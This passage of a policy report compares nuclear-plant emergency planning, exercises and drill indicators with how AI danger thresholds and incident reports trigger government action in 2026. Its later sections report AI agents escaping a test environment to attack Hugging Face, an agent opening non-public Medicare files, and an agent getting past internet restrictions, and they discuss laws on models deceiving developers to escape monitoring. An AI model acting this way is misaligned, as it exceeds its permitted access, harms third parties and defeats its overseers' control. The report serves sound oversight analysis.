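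The NRC officials advised Pennsylvania's emergency management agency to evacuate people downwind, out to 10 miles. The agency's director told Dauphin County to expect an order within minutes, and the county's emergency director warned residents over the radio. Meanwhile, the state's own radiation specialists had checked with the plant and saw no need to evacuate. The telephone lines were jammed, so they had to deliver their advice in person.

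Governor Richard Thornburgh then spoke to the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, who told him that evacuation was unnecessary and suggested that people downwind stay indoors for a short time. Thornburgh asked everyone within 10 miles to stay inside. After speaking to Hendrie again, he advised pregnant women and preschool children within 5 miles to leave, and closed schools in the area. The evacuation was advisory, although ETHW's *Panic at Three Mile Island*, a short account on an engineering history site, describes it as an order.

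The advice to leave was aimed at about 5,000 people, but more than 140,000 left, according to TMIA. ETHW puts the number at over 100,000. Planners should expect some extra evacuees, since young children need someone to go with them. But even if each of the 5,000 had taken three relatives, that would account for only 20,000 people, or about one in seven of TMIA's total.

The rest were probably not panicking. They had heard a county official warn of an evacuation, then the governor tell them to stay indoors, and then the governor say that preschool children should leave. Parents of a six-year-old could reasonably doubt that only younger children were in danger.

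| Failure in 1979 | Step that addresses it now | How it could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| NRC staff mistook a reading above the stack for one on the ground | The first recommendation depends on the plant's condition, and field teams check later doses | Someone passes on a reading by telephone without saying where it came from |
| The governor received conflicting advice | The licensee sends one agreed recommendation, and specialists confer on one call | Experts disagree about the reactor, or the NRC's chairman rings the governor |
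| Officials could not get through by telephone | Dedicated lines and backup communications | A disaster disables both |
| A county warned of an order that never came | Agreed decision-makers and prepared messages | An official speaks before the decision |
| The advisory covered a small group and left others guessing | Messages give every part of the zone something to do | People outside the zone leave anyway |

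The most important change is timing. Under today's procedure, the declaration on 28 March would have led the licensee to recommend evacuating everyone within 2 miles that morning, and people farther downwind later if the plant stayed in a General Emergency. Much of the nearby population might have left before the helicopter took its reading. But evacuating would have brought them very little benefit, because the containment held and doses outside the plant were small.

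Today's chain would have helped less in the days that followed. Over the weekend, NRC staff and outside experts disagreed about whether a hydrogen bubble in the reactor could explode. A form and a decision diagram could not have settled that disagreement, and the governor would still have had to act without knowing who was right. Guidance from FEMA (2013) calls for national spokespersons to reinforce what state and local decision-makers do, which would reduce conflicting public statements if federal officials agreed with the decision.

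A modern alert probably would not have kept most of the 140,000 at home either. Many lived more than 10 miles from the plant, where residents still receive no annual brochure. A state could now send them a phone alert telling them to stay where they are and keep the roads clear, but it would work only if they believed it, two days after hearing that the company had misled the state.

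## Testing the arrangement in exercises

Every two years, plant, state and county staff rehearse their response to a General Emergency in front of federal evaluators. They use a simulator in place of the reactor, and staff called controllers give them invented radiation readings. The plant's crew declares the emergency and recommends protective actions, then the state and counties decide what to do and prepare the public alert, as they would in an accident.

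### The scenario and the players

The licensee writes the accident scenario and, under Appendix E, must send it to the NRC at least 60 days before the exercise. State and county planners work out the offsite events with FEMA. They also settle an extent-of-play agreement, which lists the participants, the facilities they will use, and the tasks they will only simulate. Participants should not see the scenario beforehand.

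Some offsite organizations, such as schools and hospitals, demonstrate their tasks on a different day or at a different hour from the main exercise, so they don't have to wait for the simulated accident to reach them. FEMA's *After Action Report R.E. Ginna Nuclear Power Plant* covers a two-day exercise in New York in August 2019 and separate demonstrations of this kind.

Each site normally holds four of these exercises in an eight-year cycle. Over the cycle, Appendix E requires the licensee to include:

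- an armed attack on the plant;
- an accident with no release, or one too small to require protective action for the public;
- an accident that starts at a Site Area Emergency or General Emergency, or escalates rapidly to one;
- the use of emergency methods for cooling the fuel after an explosion or fire has wrecked a large part of the plant;
- cooperation between the plant's staff and outside responders.

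One exercise can cover several of these. A licensee can satisfy the requirement on fast accidents with a Site Area Emergency, so a county could go a full cycle without practising the hardest case, in which the first call reports a General Emergency.

The pandemic also disrupted the two-year schedule. Some exercises in 2020 were postponed, cancelled or held virtually, and exercises resumed in person or in mixed formats the next year, according to FEMA's *2021 Annual Report Radiological Emergency Preparedness Program* (2022).

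### What the NRC grades

The NRC grades the licensee, and FEMA grades the state and counties. The NRC's current inspection procedure, *Exercise Evaluation* (2026), took effect on 1 July 2026 and allots 80 to 85 hours to each exercise. Inspectors concentrate on how the licensee classifies the emergency, notifies officials, develops protective action recommendations and estimates doses.

Inspectors also grade how well the licensee critiques itself. They do not disclose the weaknesses they notice until the licensee has finished its critique and senior managers have reviewed it. If the licensee has found the same weaknesses, it corrects them through its ordinary programme. If it has missed one or played it down, the inspectors may treat the faulty critique as a violation. This makes sense because the regulator sees only one exercise every two years, and the licensee has to catch its own mistakes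 in the drills between.

The NRC can require another exercise if the crew performs too poorly to show that it has kept its key skills, if the scenario never tested those skills, or if too many players knew the scenario beforehand. The NRC gives the example of a licensee that reuses much of a recent practice scenario with the same people.

Sometimes a licensee and the offsite governments hold their parts of the exercise at different times. Licensee staff may then play the state and county officials over the telephone. Inspectors check that the crew chose the right recommendation and passed it on, but they don't have to evaluate what officials do with it. FEMA evaluates the officials separately, so both parts can succeed without the crew speaking to actual county officials during the exercise.

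### What FEMA grades

FEMA's evaluators observe the state and county emergency centres and the work outside them, such as traffic control and screening evacuees. They grade each organization against standards for particular tasks. The tasks in FEMA's *Radiological Emergency Preparedness (REP) Assessment Areas, Sub-elements, and Demonstration Criteria*, an older guide for evaluators, include communicating with other organizations, assessing doses and alerting the public.

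In the 1990s, evaluators worked through more than 30 objectives, each with a long list of points to check. In 1998, FEMA's review committee proposed grading the outcome instead of the steps. FEMA (2001) replaced the objectives with broader evaluation areas and set how often evaluators must assess each. Under the outcome approach, a county that alerts the right people in time can pass even if it departs from its checklist. This approach requires more judgment from evaluators, which may make grading less consistent across regions.

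FEMA sorts the problems it finds into three kinds. The deadlines below are those it has normally applied.

| Kind | Meaning | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 finding | Poor performance that could lead FEMA to conclude that offsite preparedness no longer gives reasonable assurance | About 120 days, with a remedial drill or exercise if necessary |
| Level 2 finding | Poor performance that does not by itself endanger public health and safety | The next biennial exercise |
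| Plan issue | A fault in the written plan or procedure, not in how people carried it out | The next revision of the plan |

Retraining may be enough if a crew member reads out the wrong zone and the county alerts the wrong town, but if the county's prepared message contains the wrong zone, planners have to rewrite the message. FEMA can also let a team repeat some tasks during the exercise after an evaluator explains what went wrong.

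The after-action report usually follows within about three months of an exercise. FEMA held an exercise at Three Mile Island on 16 April 2013 and published its *Three Mile Island Nuclear Generating Station After Action Report/Improvement Plan* (2013) on 9 July. The NRC makes sure the licensee knows about serious findings. If a Level 1 finding stands, FEMA can start to withdraw its approval of the offsite plan, and the NRC can start the 120-day clock that may end in a shutdown.

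Residents at the public meeting after an exercise may not be able to tell whether it failed. If the exercise went well, the NRC's representative can announce that the licensee showed it could protect the public. If it did not, the NRC's model statement is that the inspection team "was unable to conclude its review of the exercise at this time". The representative would use the same sentence if the inspectors merely needed more time.

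### Two blocked roads at Shoreham

The February 1986 exercise at Shoreham, in which the company's employees stood in for the absent governments, shows how a serious finding can arise. During the simulated evacuation, FEMA's evaluators surprised the employees with two road accidents, in which a gravel truck blocked one evacuation route and a fuel truck blocked another.

The news moved slowly through the company's emergency organization, and staff were late in sending crews to the scene and directing traffic around it. The evaluators could see this because they knew when they had delivered each message and could follow it from desk to desk. FEMA recorded a deficiency, its most serious kind of finding at the time. In February 1988, an NRC licensing board ruled that the exercise had revealed fundamental flaws in the plan. The company revised its communications and training and held another exercise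 that June, and FEMA then made a favourable finding.

The case is old and concerned the movement of traffic rather than the decision to evacuate. But the evaluators found the weakness by surprising the players, and a fully scripted evacuation might have gone smoothly without revealing it.

### The indicator for drills and exercises

Between inspections, the NRC relies partly on a percentage that each licensee calculates for itself. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013) contains the rules for this drill and exercise performance indicator, and licensees report it voluntarily. In the definition published by the NRC, the indicator is the share of opportunities to classify an emergency, notify officials or develop a recommendation that the licensee performed on time and accurately:

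indicator = (timely and accurate actions ÷ all opportunities) × 100

A General Emergency counts as four opportunities: classifying the emergency, notifying officials of it, developing a protective action recommendation, and notifying officials of that recommendation. A recommendation is timely if the crew makes it within 15 minutes of having the necessary data, and accurate if it matches what the plant's approved procedure requires for the conditions. The crew then has another 15 minutes to begin notifying officials. The count covers opportunities from the previous eight quarters.

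Licensees must count real emergencies and evaluated exercises. They may also count other drills that they formally assess, but they can't remove an opportunity afterwards because the crew did badly. A result of 90 percent or more is green, the best of the NRC's colour grades. A result below 90 percent is white, which brings extra attention from the NRC, and one below 70 percent is yellow.

Because the formula gives every action equal weight, it can hide a weakness in recommendations. Suppose a plant has 100 opportunities over two years, 14 of them recommendations. If its crews get nine of the 14 wrong and everything else right, the plant scores 91 percent and stays green. The published colour would not show the problem, but the NRC's inspectors should be able to find it by looking at the three kinds of action separately.

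An industry draft, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Proposed Performance Objectives and Associated Metrics for a Performance-Based EP Program* (2023), describes a stricter kind of measure for performance-based emergency plans. A licensee would count its misses on each objective over eight quarters. One miss would still be rated green, and two would be rated yellow. Success at easy tasks could not hide failures at hard ones, but a licensee would have a reason to hold fewer difficult drills.

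Accuracy also depends on the notification form, because one site may have to grade an entry that another site's form does not contain. In 2018 the industry proposed grading the recommendation itself instead of two separate entries on the form (Nuclear Energy Institute, *Change to the NEI 99-02 Text for the Drill/Exercise Performance Indicator*, 2018).

Drill results are almost uniformly good. Michael King, the NRC's executive director for operations, reviewed 25 years of indicators for the commissioners. His *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) reports that every indicator worse than green between 2015 and 2024 involved a plant transient, a sudden disturbance in the reactor's operation, so no plant's drill indicator fell below 90 percent in those ten years.

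That could mean crews are very good at these tasks, which they do practise often, or that the drills are too easy. When every plant passes for a decade, we can't tell from the indicator which explanation is right, or any longer which plants are better prepared.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The NRC kept the drill indicator when it overhauled its oversight after Executive Order 14300, and the July 2026 inspection procedure still uses it. NRC staff first planned a new set of indicators but dropped the idea after meeting the industry, which argued that the NRC already had the plant data it needed. The staff decided to review indicators one at a time from January 2026. *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bimonthly Public Meeting* (Benney, 2026) reports that, as of a meeting that month, the industry was preparing papers on emergency shutdowns and safety systems, not on drills.

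The NRC now inspects drills and verifies the emergency preparedness indicators every two years instead of every year. King justified the change by saying that annual inspections had found no significant performance problems. The commissioners approved it on 25 March, along with much larger cuts elsewhere, and ordered a later assessment of the combined effect of these and other regulatory changes (Herrera 2026, *Staff Requirements*).

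King also proposed that inspectors need not revisit a central emergency facility that serves several plants if they have already inspected it in the same period. This avoids duplication, but inspectors would see the facility's specialists handle fewer simulated accidents. Those specialists often take over from the control room in recommending protective action.

The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2021) lists an indicator for the reliability of the alert and notification system, which in practice mostly meant sirens. The 2025 version replaces it with an indicator for the readiness of emergency facilities and equipment. A count of working sirens becomes less useful as sites replace sirens with phone alerts, but the NRC's list no longer has an indicator devoted to whether a warning would reach the public.

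### Announced exercises and familiar scripts

Critics object that players know the date of an exercise and can guess the scenario. For many years, exercises tended to move through the emergency classes in order and end with a large release, so that FEMA could see the counties perform every task in one day. Players learned to expect the next step, and an official who knows that a General Emergency is coming can prepare the evacuation message in advance.

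The NRC accepted much of this criticism in 2011, when it required the more varied scenarios. An exercise with no radioactive release tests whether officials can avoid ordering unnecessary protective action, and one with a rapid accident tests whether they can decide with less than an hour's warning. James Lee Witt's 2003 review of Indian Point had gone further, concluding that exercises were of limited use in finding weaknesses and improving later responses. His criticism would apply even to varied scenarios if evaluators mainly checked whether people followed the plan.

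The NRC also tries to stop players from getting help during the exercise. Inspectors watch for controllers who prompt a player towards the right answer, and a licensee may have to count a prompted action as a failure. The NRC warns inspectors not to wait near where the next big decision is due, in case the players notice.

Participants still know the date in advance. The joint handbook of 1980 called for some exercises to be unannounced and for some to begin in the evening or at night, but a full exercise is hard to hold without notice because it needs federal evaluators, volunteer firefighters, bus drivers and hospital staff, many of whom have to arrange time away from other work. Unannounced tests therefore mostly have to be smaller drills, such as calling staff at night to see how many could report for duty.

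The committee behind FEMA's 1998 review proposed that every six years a FEMA controller start an unannounced drill, using a fast-breaking accident, to test whether officials could alert the public within 15 minutes. Failure would have counted as a deficiency. The drill would involve only the duty officers, the decision-makers and the people who send the alert, so it would cost far less than a full exercise. It would also test the part of the process in which advance notice helps most. Appendix E requires scenarios with fast-breaking accidents but does not require the drills to be unannounced.

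### What exercises cannot test

Even an unannounced exercise would not reproduce evacuation traffic. A police officer can show an evaluator which junction to close, and a bus driver can follow the planned route, but neither has to deal with a stalled lorry or several thousand impatient motorists. Planners could compare their evacuation time estimates with traffic after a football match or on a holiday weekend, though those drivers don't have to find their children before leaving, as some parents might in an evacuation.

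Staff, too, may behave differently in an accident than in an exercise. During an exercise, a bus driver knows that her family is safe. In an accident, she might want to collect them before starting her route. A nurse might hesitate to stay with patients inside the zone. Interviews can show whether people intend to come to work, but not how many will.

Exercises usually last a day or two, so they show little about exhaustion, or about what officials would do after a week of conflicting advice like that at Three Mile Island. They also remove most of the consequences of the decision. A governor who orders an evacuation in an exercise doesn't close businesses, frighten voters or move nursing-home patients, so an evaluator cannot tell whether the governor would decide the same way in a real emergency.

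## What AI alert levels and incident reports trigger today

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the highest danger level for cybersecurity on the company's own scale. It released the model two days later. The announcement did not oblige any government to approve the release, warn anyone or strengthen its defences.

Laws and company policies can attach different consequences to an alert level or an incident. A duty to report requires the company to tell somebody. A power to act lets an official decide whether and how to intervene. An action decided in advance gives officials a default response, as the emergency plans around a reactor do. The table covers the main American and European triggers as of December 2026.

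| Trigger | Who declares it | Who must be told | By when | What government must then do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a danger threshold in a developer's own framework | The developer | No particular official; California requires large developers to publish a risk summary | When the developer releases the model | Nothing |
| A model becomes a "covered frontier model" under the June 2026 executive order | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | The developer, "as appropriate" | No set time | Nothing specified in the order |
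| Critical safety incident, California (SB 53) | The developer | The state's Office of Emergency Services; a suitable public authority if life is in imminent danger | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Review the report |
| Safety incident, New York (RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027) | The developer | The state | 72 hours | No protective step specified |
| Serious incident, EU AI Act | The developer of a model with "systemic risk" | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Nothing fixed; the Commission may intervene |
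| An auditor finds a fault under the White House accord | The company's own team or its outside auditor | A committee of the company's board | No set time | Nothing |

The only firm government duty in the last column is California's, and it is a duty to read the report.

### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's scale is part of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is at the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

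On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and it published this first warning the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It confirmed the level on 1 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release on 3 September, 28 days after the first finding.

During those four weeks, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and strengthened its safeguards. It trained the model to refuse more requests, added monitoring and reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards are meant to catch prohibited requests that the model does not refuse.

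OpenAI wrote the scale, ran or commissioned the tests, and decided the safeguards were good enough. A nuclear licensee also declares its own emergencies, but it has to agree on its action levels with the state and get the NRC to approve them. No outside body had to agree to the threshold for Astra or to the safeguards that allowed its release.

OpenAI's arrangement includes an action decided in advance. Software monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and stops activity that may be unauthorized. In ChatGPT, the user may be asked to review the action before the model continues, while a task running through OpenAI's programming interface stops. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the monitoring could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. The monitor can act during a task, much faster than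 any official could. But it controls only OpenAI's product, so it cannot repair a hospital's software or tell a water company to disconnect a vulnerable system.

### Anthropic's thresholds and the pauses of 2026

Anthropic has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it concluded that Mythos 5 could substantially help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but that it had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic does not appear to have declared its AI research threshold crossed.

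Anthropic's policy once contained a stronger commitment, to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The old pledge set out an action in advance, but only Anthropic could enforce it, and its removal shows how easily a developer can change its own commitments.

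Developers paused work in 2026, mostly in response to incidents. After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI halted certain frontier training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the attack and the early findings on Astra as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, by which time it had put new security requirements in place, and was still holding back some smaller experiments in September.

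Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused most remaining tool-use work on its most capable models. Press Trust of India traced that decision to a training run on 20 September in which an agent got past restrictions on its internet access.

These pauses may well have reduced the danger, and they delayed the companies' work in a competitive market. But the companies chose when to stop, what to exempt and when to resume. A government planning to rely on a pause would not have known beforehand whether one would happen.

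### What the incident laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train the largest models. It recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, leads to actual harm;
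- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

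These definitions leave out many events that a government would want to know about. For example, if an agent breaks into a public agency's server and copies files without hurting anyone, the incident falls outside the first three categories, which apply only after harm has happened. It falls under the fourth only if the agent deceived its own developer and the episode increased catastrophic risk. Only this fourth category, which covers deception, resembles the nuclear practice of declaring an emergency from early signs.

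SB 53 also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months. These summaries give the state some information about unreleased models. But a model may go from a first warning to release in four weeks, so both could happen between summaries.

New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither state's law requires officials to take protective action when they receive a report.

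The EU's AI Act uses a broader definition of a serious incident, which includes serious harm to property or the environment, breaches of fundamental-rights law and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Its voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A developer that follows the code sends a first report within two days of learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

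EU law also presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks and take on further duties, such as testing and securing the model. This measurable threshold triggers the developer's duties automatically, but it does not commit the Commission to act.

### What governments may do

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, require safety measures, and restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3 percent of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a suspected EU-wide risk. The Commission may then use its powers to assess the matter but does not have to.

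The American government acted much faster in June 2026, without any equivalent law on AI. On 12 June, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To be sure of complying, the company cut off access to both models for all its customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

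The government used its export control authority, which lets it restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The directive required any foreign person to have a licence from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security to use the models, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). The government was concerned about a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reported that a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found it.

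The episode shows that the United States has a means of stopping a model, since the government stopped two in an afternoon. It is weaker evidence of a working emergency procedure, because the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern and Anthropic thought the government had misunderstood the flaw. After talks in Washington, the department partly relaxed the controls and then lifted them on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Neither side explained what technical changes, if any, had settled the matter, so other developers could not learn from the case what would lead to such an order or end it.

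The government used a milder form of the same power that month when it asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners. OpenAI complied but argued that such oversight "should not become the long-term default". Its objection has some merit, because without a published test for such requests, companies have little to plan around and the public can't judge whether officials are being consistent.

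### The American threshold

Ten days before the export order, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that creates a government threshold for AI. Under this order, federal agencies develop a classified process for measuring a model's cyber capabilities. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".

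The order then provides for a voluntary framework that lets a developer do three things. The developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies. It may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. It may also work with the government to choose which partners get early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure can improve their defences.

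Choosing those partners comes closest to protecting people outside the company. If a power company can use a new model to find its own weaknesses a few weeks before attackers have a similar tool, it has some warning time. But participation is voluntary for the developer, and the order does not specify which companies to warn or what repairs they should make.

The order also required the federal cybersecurity agency to issue directives on defending civilian government systems within 30 days, and the Treasury to form a clearinghouse in the same period to coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws. These measures could be valuable in an emergency, but their deadlines ran from the date of the order, and a new designation by the NSA does not require the agencies to repeat them.

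The order expressly rules out using this section to require a licence or approval for new models. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* quotes a White House statement that oversight of AI models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". The export order of 12 June used a separate legal power, so it did not contradict the rule against licensing, but it affected Anthropic's customers much as a refused licence would have.

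Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. In *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), Ana Maria Constantin reported that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The secret text might commit an agency to some action that the order leaves out, but a hospital or a state governor could not prepare for that action without being told about it.

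The government could also get early information by testing models before their release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes voluntary agreements under which five large developers let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation do this testing. The center had completed more than 40 assessments by then, but it had no permanent basis in law.

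### The September accord and the channel with China

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* both describe it as voluntary. Each company agrees to:

- monitor its models during training and deployment, and prevent them from gaining unintended access to technical systems;
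- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them;
- appoint an independent board committee to receive the findings and make sure that the company fixes any faults.

If the companies follow it, the accord could expose problems that a developer would otherwise miss or excuse. The outside auditor addresses a fair criticism of OpenAI's Critical designation, that the company assessed itself. But the government does not appoint the auditor or set a common method, and the reports go to the company's board. The accord also gives auditors no government contact to call if they find a dangerous fault.

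Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this "self-policing" with the government scrutiny that the June order had envisaged. On 4 October the president also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, by about the beginning of February 2027.

The United States announced another warning channel, this one for AI incidents, on 25 September after a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping of China. Axios reported that the two countries had agreed to a dialogue on AI. The channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other, but it does not by itself settle what a government that receives a warning should do for its own people.

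### The Medicare files: 83 days to an email

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into the website that publishes Medicare statistics and opened files that were not public. The agent was for internal use and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The table uses Australian dates and draws mainly on the description of documents tabled in parliament in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

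| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the website | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 at most |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and reports it to the national cyber security centre | 88 |
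| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public and announces a taskforce | 97 |

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* is the source for the report to the cyber security centre, and National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access* is the source for the briefing.

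OpenAI sent its email at 2:42 in the morning to an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed it for almost 36 hours. A nuclear licensee, by comparison, has 15 minutes to notify a warning point where somebody is always on duty. Services Australia then took a few days to confirm the flaw, and the news took nine days in all to reach the prime minister's office. The agency closed the website and moved its data to more secure systems, which it could do as the site's owner, and no official used a special power over AI.

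Albanese told reporters that he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected, but conceded that it was better to inform people "even with partial information" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

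If OpenAI first learned of the breach on 12 August, a 72-hour legal reporting deadline would have brought the news by 15 August, 26 days sooner. California's 15-day deadline would have brought it two weeks sooner, assuming the incident qualified. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, because both count from the company's discovery.

Those weeks were the largest part of the delay, and they are harder to shorten by law. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past evaluation and training runs. The Australian agencies had not detected it, and Kwon agreed that they might never have done so without the email. The week before the hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its records for similar incidents, and it has notified more than 100 organizations worldwide. A deadline that starts at discovery could discourage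 such searches unless the law also requires developers to search.

The three-month delay did little visible harm. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the information as "not particularly sensitive". If the breach had been more damaging, the government would have been unable to warn patients or repair the flaw during that time.

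The political response included a call for the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear at an Australian Senate inquiry on AI (Reuters, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI*, 2026). The government's taskforce is examining gaps in reporting and enforcement, and ministers are considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome. *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, from the Russian outlet The Insider, cites a report by ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, that officials thought it unlikely that OpenAI had broken Australian law. Dedicated AI safety legislation is expected in 2027.

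### Hugging Face: the companies responded first

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report, its posts on Astra and press accounts.

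| Date | Who acted | What they did | On what authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Disclosed the attack | Its own decision |
| 20 July | OpenAI | Found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them | Control of its own systems |
| After 20 July | OpenAI | Paused certain frontier training for two weeks | Its own decision |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research | Published reports on the attack | Voluntary |
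| 28 August | OpenAI | Restarted its largest paused training run | Its own new security requirements |
| Early September | Senator Josh Hawley | Opened an inquiry into OpenAI | The Senate's power to investigate |

OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents a week after it ended and four days after the victim made it public. That was still far quicker than in the Medicare case, probably because hundreds of agents attacking a technology company are easier to notice than one agent opening files on a statistics website. The Senate inquiry could establish what went wrong and lead to a new law, but it began about eight weeks after the attack, long after the agents had been contained.

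OpenAI's account of the response in *Path to Astra* doesn't mention any government ordering it to stop the agents or pause the training, or approving the restart. OpenAI may not have needed government help, since it could switch off its own agents. But if a stolen model, or one running on computers outside its developer's control, attacked other organizations, they would have to defend themselves, and none of the triggers in the first table comes with instructions for doing that.

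OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public models at the time would have prevented the attack, but the agents in both cases were working inside the company without those safeguards. The American government's 30 days of early access and California's published risk summary are tied to a model's release, so neither would have given warning of an agent that was never meant for the public.

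## What a pre-planned link between AI alerts and government action would need

A government would need to make most of its decisions before an AI alert arrived in order to act on it promptly, as states do for reactor emergencies. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for this, with ten recommendations to the US government that included plans for particular AI emergencies, agreed "triggers" for activating them, and regular drills. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) found that no existing resource systematically matched a wide range of AI scenarios with the response each would require. Incident databases sort failures by cause and harm, and most work on preparedness covers a single threat or a few chosen scenarios.

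### A named official who can act

A duty officer takes a nuclear plant licensee's call at any hour and knows which governor or county executive can order an evacuation. American AI companies have no equivalent number to call. In one scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, even worried employees do not know whom to tell. The paper recommends a hotline staffed by people trained to recognize AI emergencies, a unit that would alert national security advisers, and auditors inside AI companies, modelled on the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Without such auditors, the government would hear mostly what a company chose to report. In the scenario, "the federal government" halts the system's development once warning signs appear, but it is unclear who would sign the order.

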